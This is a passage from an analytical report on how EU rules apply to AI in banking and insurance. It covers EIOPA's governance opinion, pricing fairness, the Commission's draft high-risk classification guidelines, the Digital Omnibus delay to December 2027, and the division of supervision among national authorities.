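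On discrimination, EIOPA pointed to a distinction the Commission had drawn in earlier guidelines on equal treatment of men and women. An insurer may charge more for a car with a larger engine, even though men on average drive more powerful cars, because engine size is relevant to the risk. It may not set car insurance prices by the driver's height or weight, because that would mostly mean charging by sex indirectly.

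EIOPA was more specific than the AI Act about who does what inside an insurer. The board is responsible for the overall use of AI and must know enough about it to understand the risks. The compliance and audit functions check that the firm's use of AI is lawful, and the data protection officer checks the processing of personal data. The actuarial function, whose tasks include giving an opinion on underwriting policy, controls the AI systems within its own area. An insurer may add an AI officer or a committee, or outsource some of the checking, but it remains responsible. It is also responsible for the systems it buys, and EIOPA suggests contract clauses, outside audits and testing if the supplier will not reveal how a system works.

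EIOPA said it was creating no new requirements. Insurance Europe had complained that the draft left unclear whether EIOPA meant to apply the AI Act's risk management system for high-risk AI to every use of AI in insurance. EIOPA ruled this out in the final text. The text's headings are still close to the AI Act's list for high-risk systems, as William Fry noted, so in practice the two differ mainly in how much an insurer must do under each heading.

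EIOPA plans to look at how national supervisors are following the opinion two years after publication, in August 2027.

### The gap for life and health pricing

EIOPA said in its announcement (2025) that it left high-risk systems out of the opinion "to avoid regulatory complexities". According to William Fry, the Commission's draft guidelines place systems used solely for claims management outside the high-risk category. A life insurer that uses AI for both claims and premiums therefore has EIOPA's guidance for its claims-only systems but not for its pricing model, where it has many more duties. Adding a fraud check to the pricing model does not change this unless the check is a separate system with its own purpose.

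Sectoral law still applies to the pricing model, and an insurer that follows the opinion anyway will probably have done much of the work needed to comply with the AI Act, but it would still have to settle several questions alone. Solvency II requires complete, accurate and appropriate data for calculating the money an insurer sets aside for future claims, and more detailed rules also cover data for underwriting. It is unclear how far data that meet these requirements would satisfy Article 10. The actuarial function's opinion on underwriting policy is also unlikely to count as human oversight under Article 14, because it does not involve anyone who can override the price offered to a particular applicant.

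Fairness may be the hardest of these questions. Insurers traditionally regard a price as fair if people with the same risk pay the same. In an annex of examples from an expert group, EIOPA acknowledged that this can conflict with measures of fairness between groups. Suppose only applicants with a low risk of dying early get the standard premium, and they make up 80% of one group and 60% of another. Demographic parity, one of the measures in the annex, would require the same share of each group to get that premium, say 70%. Some low-risk people in the first group would then pay more, and some higher-risk people in the second would get the standard premium. EIOPA left insurers to choose the measures that suit their business. In life and health pricing, the AI Act is partly meant to protect applicants' fundamental rights, so insurers might reasonably want a supervisor's view before choosing.

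EIOPA does not appear to have published a comparison like the EBA's for these systems. The closest document is a July 2024 factsheet, published a year before the opinion, that outlines the extra duties for providers and deployers of high-risk systems and how insurance law continues to apply. The law firm CMS described the factsheet in *EIOPA* (2024) as a "preliminary high-level overview".

EIOPA has since worked mostly on narrowing the high-risk category. In April 2026 its chair, Petra Hielkema, wrote to the EU institutions, arguing that Solvency II, the Insurance Distribution Directive and DORA already address a number of the risks covered by the AI Act (A&L Goodbody, 2026). The letter proposed two amendments, which are quoted in full in *EIOPA – proposte di modifica all'AI Act* (Faccendini, Tenaglia, Simionato and colleagues, 2026). One would allow the three European Supervisory Authorities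 to contribute to guidelines on applying the Act to financial firms. The other would remove from point 5(c) any system "relying solely on" GLMs or generalised additive models (GAMs) under human supervision.

A GAM is a more flexible relative of a GLM. It replaces the fixed weight for a fact such as age with a curve:

log(expected cost) = *a* + *f*<sub>1</sub>(age) + *f*<sub>2</sub>(blood pressure) + …

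The computer works out the shape of each curve from the data, and an actuary can plot the curves one at a time to see what the model does.

The Actuarial Association of Europe (2026) endorsed the proposal. It argued that these models are transparent, that important changes to them require human intervention, and that treating them as high-risk would distract supervisors from newer, less understood systems. The last point is persuasive if supervisors have few AI specialists. But transparency makes unfairness easier to find only if somebody looks for it, and the exclusion would remove the AI Act's duty to look. The wording would also leave room for dispute, because "solely" seems to rule out a GLM that takes some inputs from a neural network, and insurers may disagree about how much supervision is enough.

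EIOPA returned to the subject on 10 July 2026 in a letter to the Commission, *Letter and technical annex on the exclusion of GLMs and GAMs* (2026). Four days later, a summary for the actuaries' association, *EC Guidelines on Classifying High-Risk AI Systems* (Hadjistyllis, 2026), still treated the status of life and health pricing models as a question for the Commission to settle in its guidelines.

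If EIOPA's view is adopted, insurers that use simpler models to price life and health cover would be governed mainly by sectoral law. In its 2025 opinion, EIOPA said that sectoral law requires adequate governance of mathematical models whether or not they count as AI. Insurers that use more complex models would still have to work out for themselves how to apply Solvency II and the AI Act together.

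## What the Commission and lawmakers did next

EIOPA was trying to influence the Commission's guidelines on which AI systems count as high-risk. The guidelines were due on 2 February 2026, but the Commission published only a draft, on 19 May. According to DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026), the Commission used the extra time to incorporate stakeholders' comments.

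### The draft guidelines on high-risk systems

Those comments probably did not come from the workshops. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) say that the Commission took into account "the outcome of a stakeholder consultation" and the views of member states on the AI Board, where national representatives coordinate how they apply the Act. This was almost certainly the consultation on high-risk systems that the Commission held in the summer of 2025, which was open to every industry. The passage does not mention the finance workshops or the 2024 consultation.

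The AI Act does not define creditworthiness, so the Commission proposed a definition. Evaluating it means judging a person's ability and willingness to pay for credit or services, whether from financial data such as income or from facts such as age, education and address. A credit score is any representation of the result, including a ranking or a label, so a lender cannot leave the high-risk category by replacing a number with red, amber and green. The *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* would sort common banking systems like this:

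| What the system does | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Scores applicants for consumer loans or mortgages | Yes |
| Sets an interest rate, using a score from a separate system | No |
| Judges the applicant and sets the rate in one integrated process | Yes |
| Detects forged payslips or identity documents | No, even if the result feeds into the credit decision |
| Checks for money laundering | No, unless it also helps to assess creditworthiness |
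| Helps applicants fill in the form | No |
| Values the house that secures a mortgage | No |
| Watches existing loans for signs of default, solely for the bank's internal prudential purposes | No |

A bank's developers could well have asked about several of these systems in October 2024, and the third workshop covered money laundering. This overlap is weak evidence that the workshops had any influence, because anyone writing guidelines on credit scoring would have had to deal with pricing and fraud.

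The treatment of pricing gives banks a reason to keep it in a separate system from credit scoring. The scoring system would still be high-risk, but the bank would not have to test and document the pricing system to the same standard. Applicants could lose protection as a result, since an unfairly high interest rate can prevent someone from borrowing, just as a rejection can.

The exclusion for tools that help applicants is also doubtful. It covers software that explains terms on the form, but also software that shows applicants how an answer might change their chance of approval, which requires some information about how the bank scores people. If such software wrongly discourages people in one group from applying, the bank will have no rejected applications from those people to check for bias.

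The Commission also proposed to limit the credit category to essential services. Point 5 of Annex III concerns access to such services, and the draft lists bank accounts, payment services, loans, mortgages and higher credit card limits as essential. It excludes share purchases, margin trading (borrowing against securities to buy more of them), premium credit cards and special loans such as travel loans. A provider who relies on this limit must show the authority that the system is only for non-essential services.

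Most banks will gain little from the limit, because a model that scores applicants for both ordinary personal loans and travel loans remains high-risk. A specialist travel lender could gain a lot, even if its model were just as unfair to the same people.

Banks that use one default-risk model for several purposes would get some relief, because the AI Act compliance check would cover only lending decisions, not other uses such as capital calculations.

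For life and health insurance, the draft defines risk assessment broadly, to include deciding whether to offer, refuse or withdraw cover, and on what terms. Pricing covers the methods and criteria for setting premiums. A system used for either task is high-risk, so one that decided to exclude back problems from someone's health policy would be high-risk even if it didn't affect the premium. Product design falls outside the category, as William Fry notes. An insurer could use AI to design a policy for people with diabetes without taking on the high-risk duties, unless the system also decided which of those people could buy it.

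The high-risk guidelines were still a draft on 30 July 2026, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), although the Commission had adopted its final transparency guidelines ten days earlier. No final high-risk guidelines seem to have appeared by early December. The European Commission's page *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) says that the examples are not exhaustive and may change. Even the final version will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

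### Guidance on overlapping laws

A bank can use the classification guidelines to determine whether its model is high-risk, but they do not cover whether a validation under banking law also satisfies the AI Act's accuracy requirement. Article 96(1)(e) of the Act requires the Commission to issue separate guidelines on how the Act relates to other EU law. These may be more useful to firms that had complained of duplication, and they would also be closest to the guidance for which the Commission ran the 2024 consultation.

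The Commission announced, in a text reposted in the European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, that the AI Office was preparing instructions on applying the Act "alongside other relevant EU legislation" and that a series of guidelines would follow during 2026. The Commission does not appear to have published any guidelines on the Act and financial law by early December.

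The Commission has made more progress on the fundamental rights impact assessment required of lenders and of life and health insurers. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission asked for feedback on a draft template in November 2026. The AI Office wrote the template with input from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights. Feedback is open until 15 January 2027, and deployers had until 4 December 2026 to volunteer to test the template. Once it is final, deployers must use it and send the results to the market surveillance authority. The newsletter does not connect the template with the finance workshops.

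### Parliament's resolution on AI in finance

Members of the European Parliament also wanted more guidance. They set out their requests in the European Parliament's *Impact of artificial intelligence on the financial sector* (2025), a resolution they adopted on 25 November 2025, four days after the date of the EBA's letter on its mapping exercise. Such resolutions do not bind the Commission. Parliament asked it to:

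- give clear and practical guidance on how existing financial law applies to AI, in consultation with supervisors and stakeholders;
- address inconsistencies between the AI Act and financial law, both while implementing the Act and in the Digital Omnibus;
- assess, with the ESAs, whether DORA's rules on leaving a technology supplier can work for AI models that run on the supplier's own infrastructure;
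- assess whether special test environments for AI in finance would be worthwhile.

The request about suppliers reflects how hard it can be to switch between them. A bank may be able to move its customer records to another cloud company, but if it has built its customer service around a language model that only one company offers, it cannot take the model with it, and a replacement may behave differently. Parliament noted that most financial firms rely on only a few suppliers to host and develop their models.

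Parliament leaned towards the industry's side in the main dispute. It considered existing financial law "mainly sufficient" for AI in its current form and warned that more legislation would add complexity and uncertainty. It was also concerned that overlaps between the AI Act and financial law were slowing AI adoption, but did not estimate their cost.

The text still gave consumer groups some support. Parliament wanted continuous monitoring for gaps in the law, particularly to protect consumer rights and privacy, and noted that the Commission can review the list of high-risk uses. It also acknowledged that supervisors lack AI expertise. This weakens the case for relying on existing law, which protects customers only if someone can enforce it.

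The preamble refers to fifteen reports, strategies and papers, from bodies including the ESAs, the ECB and the Bank for International Settlements. The resolution mentions neither the workshops nor the 2024 consultation. The simplest explanation for the omission is that the Commission had published no results for Parliament to cite. Parliament asked the Commission to consult stakeholders on guidance for finance, which the Commission had started doing 17 months earlier.

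### The Digital Omnibus

The resolution refers to the "upcoming" Digital Omnibus, but the Commission had proposed that law six days earlier, on 19 November 2025. The resolution therefore came too late to shape the proposal, although Parliament could still change it in negotiations with the Council, which represents the member states' governments.

Parliament and the Council reached a political agreement on 7 May 2026. The law firm Garrigues (2026) reported that the Council gave its final approval on 29 June. The amending law entered into force on 27 July, six days before the duties for credit scoring and for life and health insurance would have begun. Marcelin (2026) reports in *AI Act – Implementation timeline*, a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, that the new date of 2 December 2027 applies to every use listed in Annex III.

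Lawmakers had a good reason to delay, because the harmonised standards were late. The AI Act sets broad requirements, such as an appropriate level of accuracy, and leaves the technical detail to these standards. A company that follows the relevant standard is presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. The European standards bodies missed their first deadline, in April 2025, and an extended one that August. Marcelin reports that they published one standard for high-risk systems in October 2026 and were still developing the rest.

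That standard covers quality management, where banks need the least help because they have a waiver. They are still waiting for standards on matters such as data quality and human oversight, where they have no waiver. Leaseurope (2026), the European leasing federation, pointed out to its members that the new starting date is fixed, so the duties will presumably begin even if the remaining standards are late again.

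The Omnibus does less about overlap with financial law. Its recitals describe a new power for the Commission to limit AI Act requirements if another EU law already gives equivalent protection. But this power applies only to certain product safety laws, such as those on medical devices, and not to banking or insurance law. A manufacturer may therefore be able to drop a duplicated requirement, while a bank facing similar duplication has only the relief that lawmakers gave it in 2024.

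Some smaller changes in the Omnibus could also matter in finance. The original Act let only the smallest companies use a simplified quality management system, and the Omnibus extends this to all small and medium-sized enterprises. A small software company that sells scoring models to banks could benefit, since it does not get the waiver that banks get. Providers who decide that a listed system is not high-risk must still register it, but with less information.

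Lawmakers wrote that "consultations of stakeholders" had shown the need for further changes, without naming the consultations. The 2024 consultation on finance could be among them, but the only established connection is that it came earlier.

### Relief for firms, a longer wait for applicants

Banks welcomed the delay, according to Clancy's *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (2026). AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* (2026) reports that the technology trade associations CCIA and DIGITALEUROPE called the May agreement a missed opportunity for deeper simplification, while BEUC, the European consumer organisation, said it weakened key protections. All three groups were reacting to the whole package, not to its effects on finance in particular.

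Both sides have a point about finance. A bank that had to certify its scoring model in August 2026 would have had no standards to follow, and might have had to repeat much of the work once they appeared. But someone who applies for a loan in early 2027 will do so before the lender has to look for bias under Article 10 or assess the effect on fundamental rights. Banking, consumer credit and data protection law still give this applicant some protection, but not all that lawmakers considered necessary when they put credit scoring on the high-risk list.

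The delay might also leave some systems exempt after 2027. Under Article 111 of the original Act, the duties apply to a high-risk system already in use on the starting date only if its design later changes significantly. If this cut-off has moved with the starting date, a bank could introduce a new scoring model in November 2027 and keep it outside the high-risk rules for years. This would depend largely on whether regular retraining counts as a significant change.

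Lawmakers delayed some rules, but not the one requiring that customers be told when they are dealing with a chatbot, unless it is obvious. That rule has applied since August 2026. It covers many more bank customers than the rules on credit scoring, but it is much easier to meet, since a sentence at the start of the conversation may be enough.

### National supervisors

Financial supervisors enforce the high-risk rules for financial firms by default, but member states still had to set this up in national law. Ireland included the Central Bank of Ireland among the authorities it chose in 2025. The Central Bank supervises both banks and insurers, so it can cover both financial uses on the high-risk list.

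Italy's 2025 law on AI made the national cybersecurity agency the general market surveillance authority, but gave the role for financial firms to the Bank of Italy, the insurance supervisor IVASS and the securities regulator Consob. An Italian group that offers both mortgages and life insurance could therefore have two supervisors applying the same data requirements to similar models.

Parliament noted in its resolution that authorities other than financial supervisors will supervise AI systems that are not high-risk. Even in a country with one financial supervisor, more than one authority may therefore oversee the AI used in a single loan application. If a chatbot guides the customer through the form and a separate model scores the answers, the financial supervisor would check the scoring model, and a different authority might check the chatbot. A customer who received misleading advice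 and then a rejection might not know where to complain.

The EBA planned to work on this problem in 2026 and 2027 by encouraging banking and payments supervisors to cooperate with the market surveillance authorities and by giving input to the AI Office. Authorities can also compare their approaches in the AI Board's subgroup on financial services, but there is little public information about what the subgroup has done. Member states shared their experience of market surveillance at the full Board's meeting on 18 November 2026, but Uuk mentions no discussion of finance.
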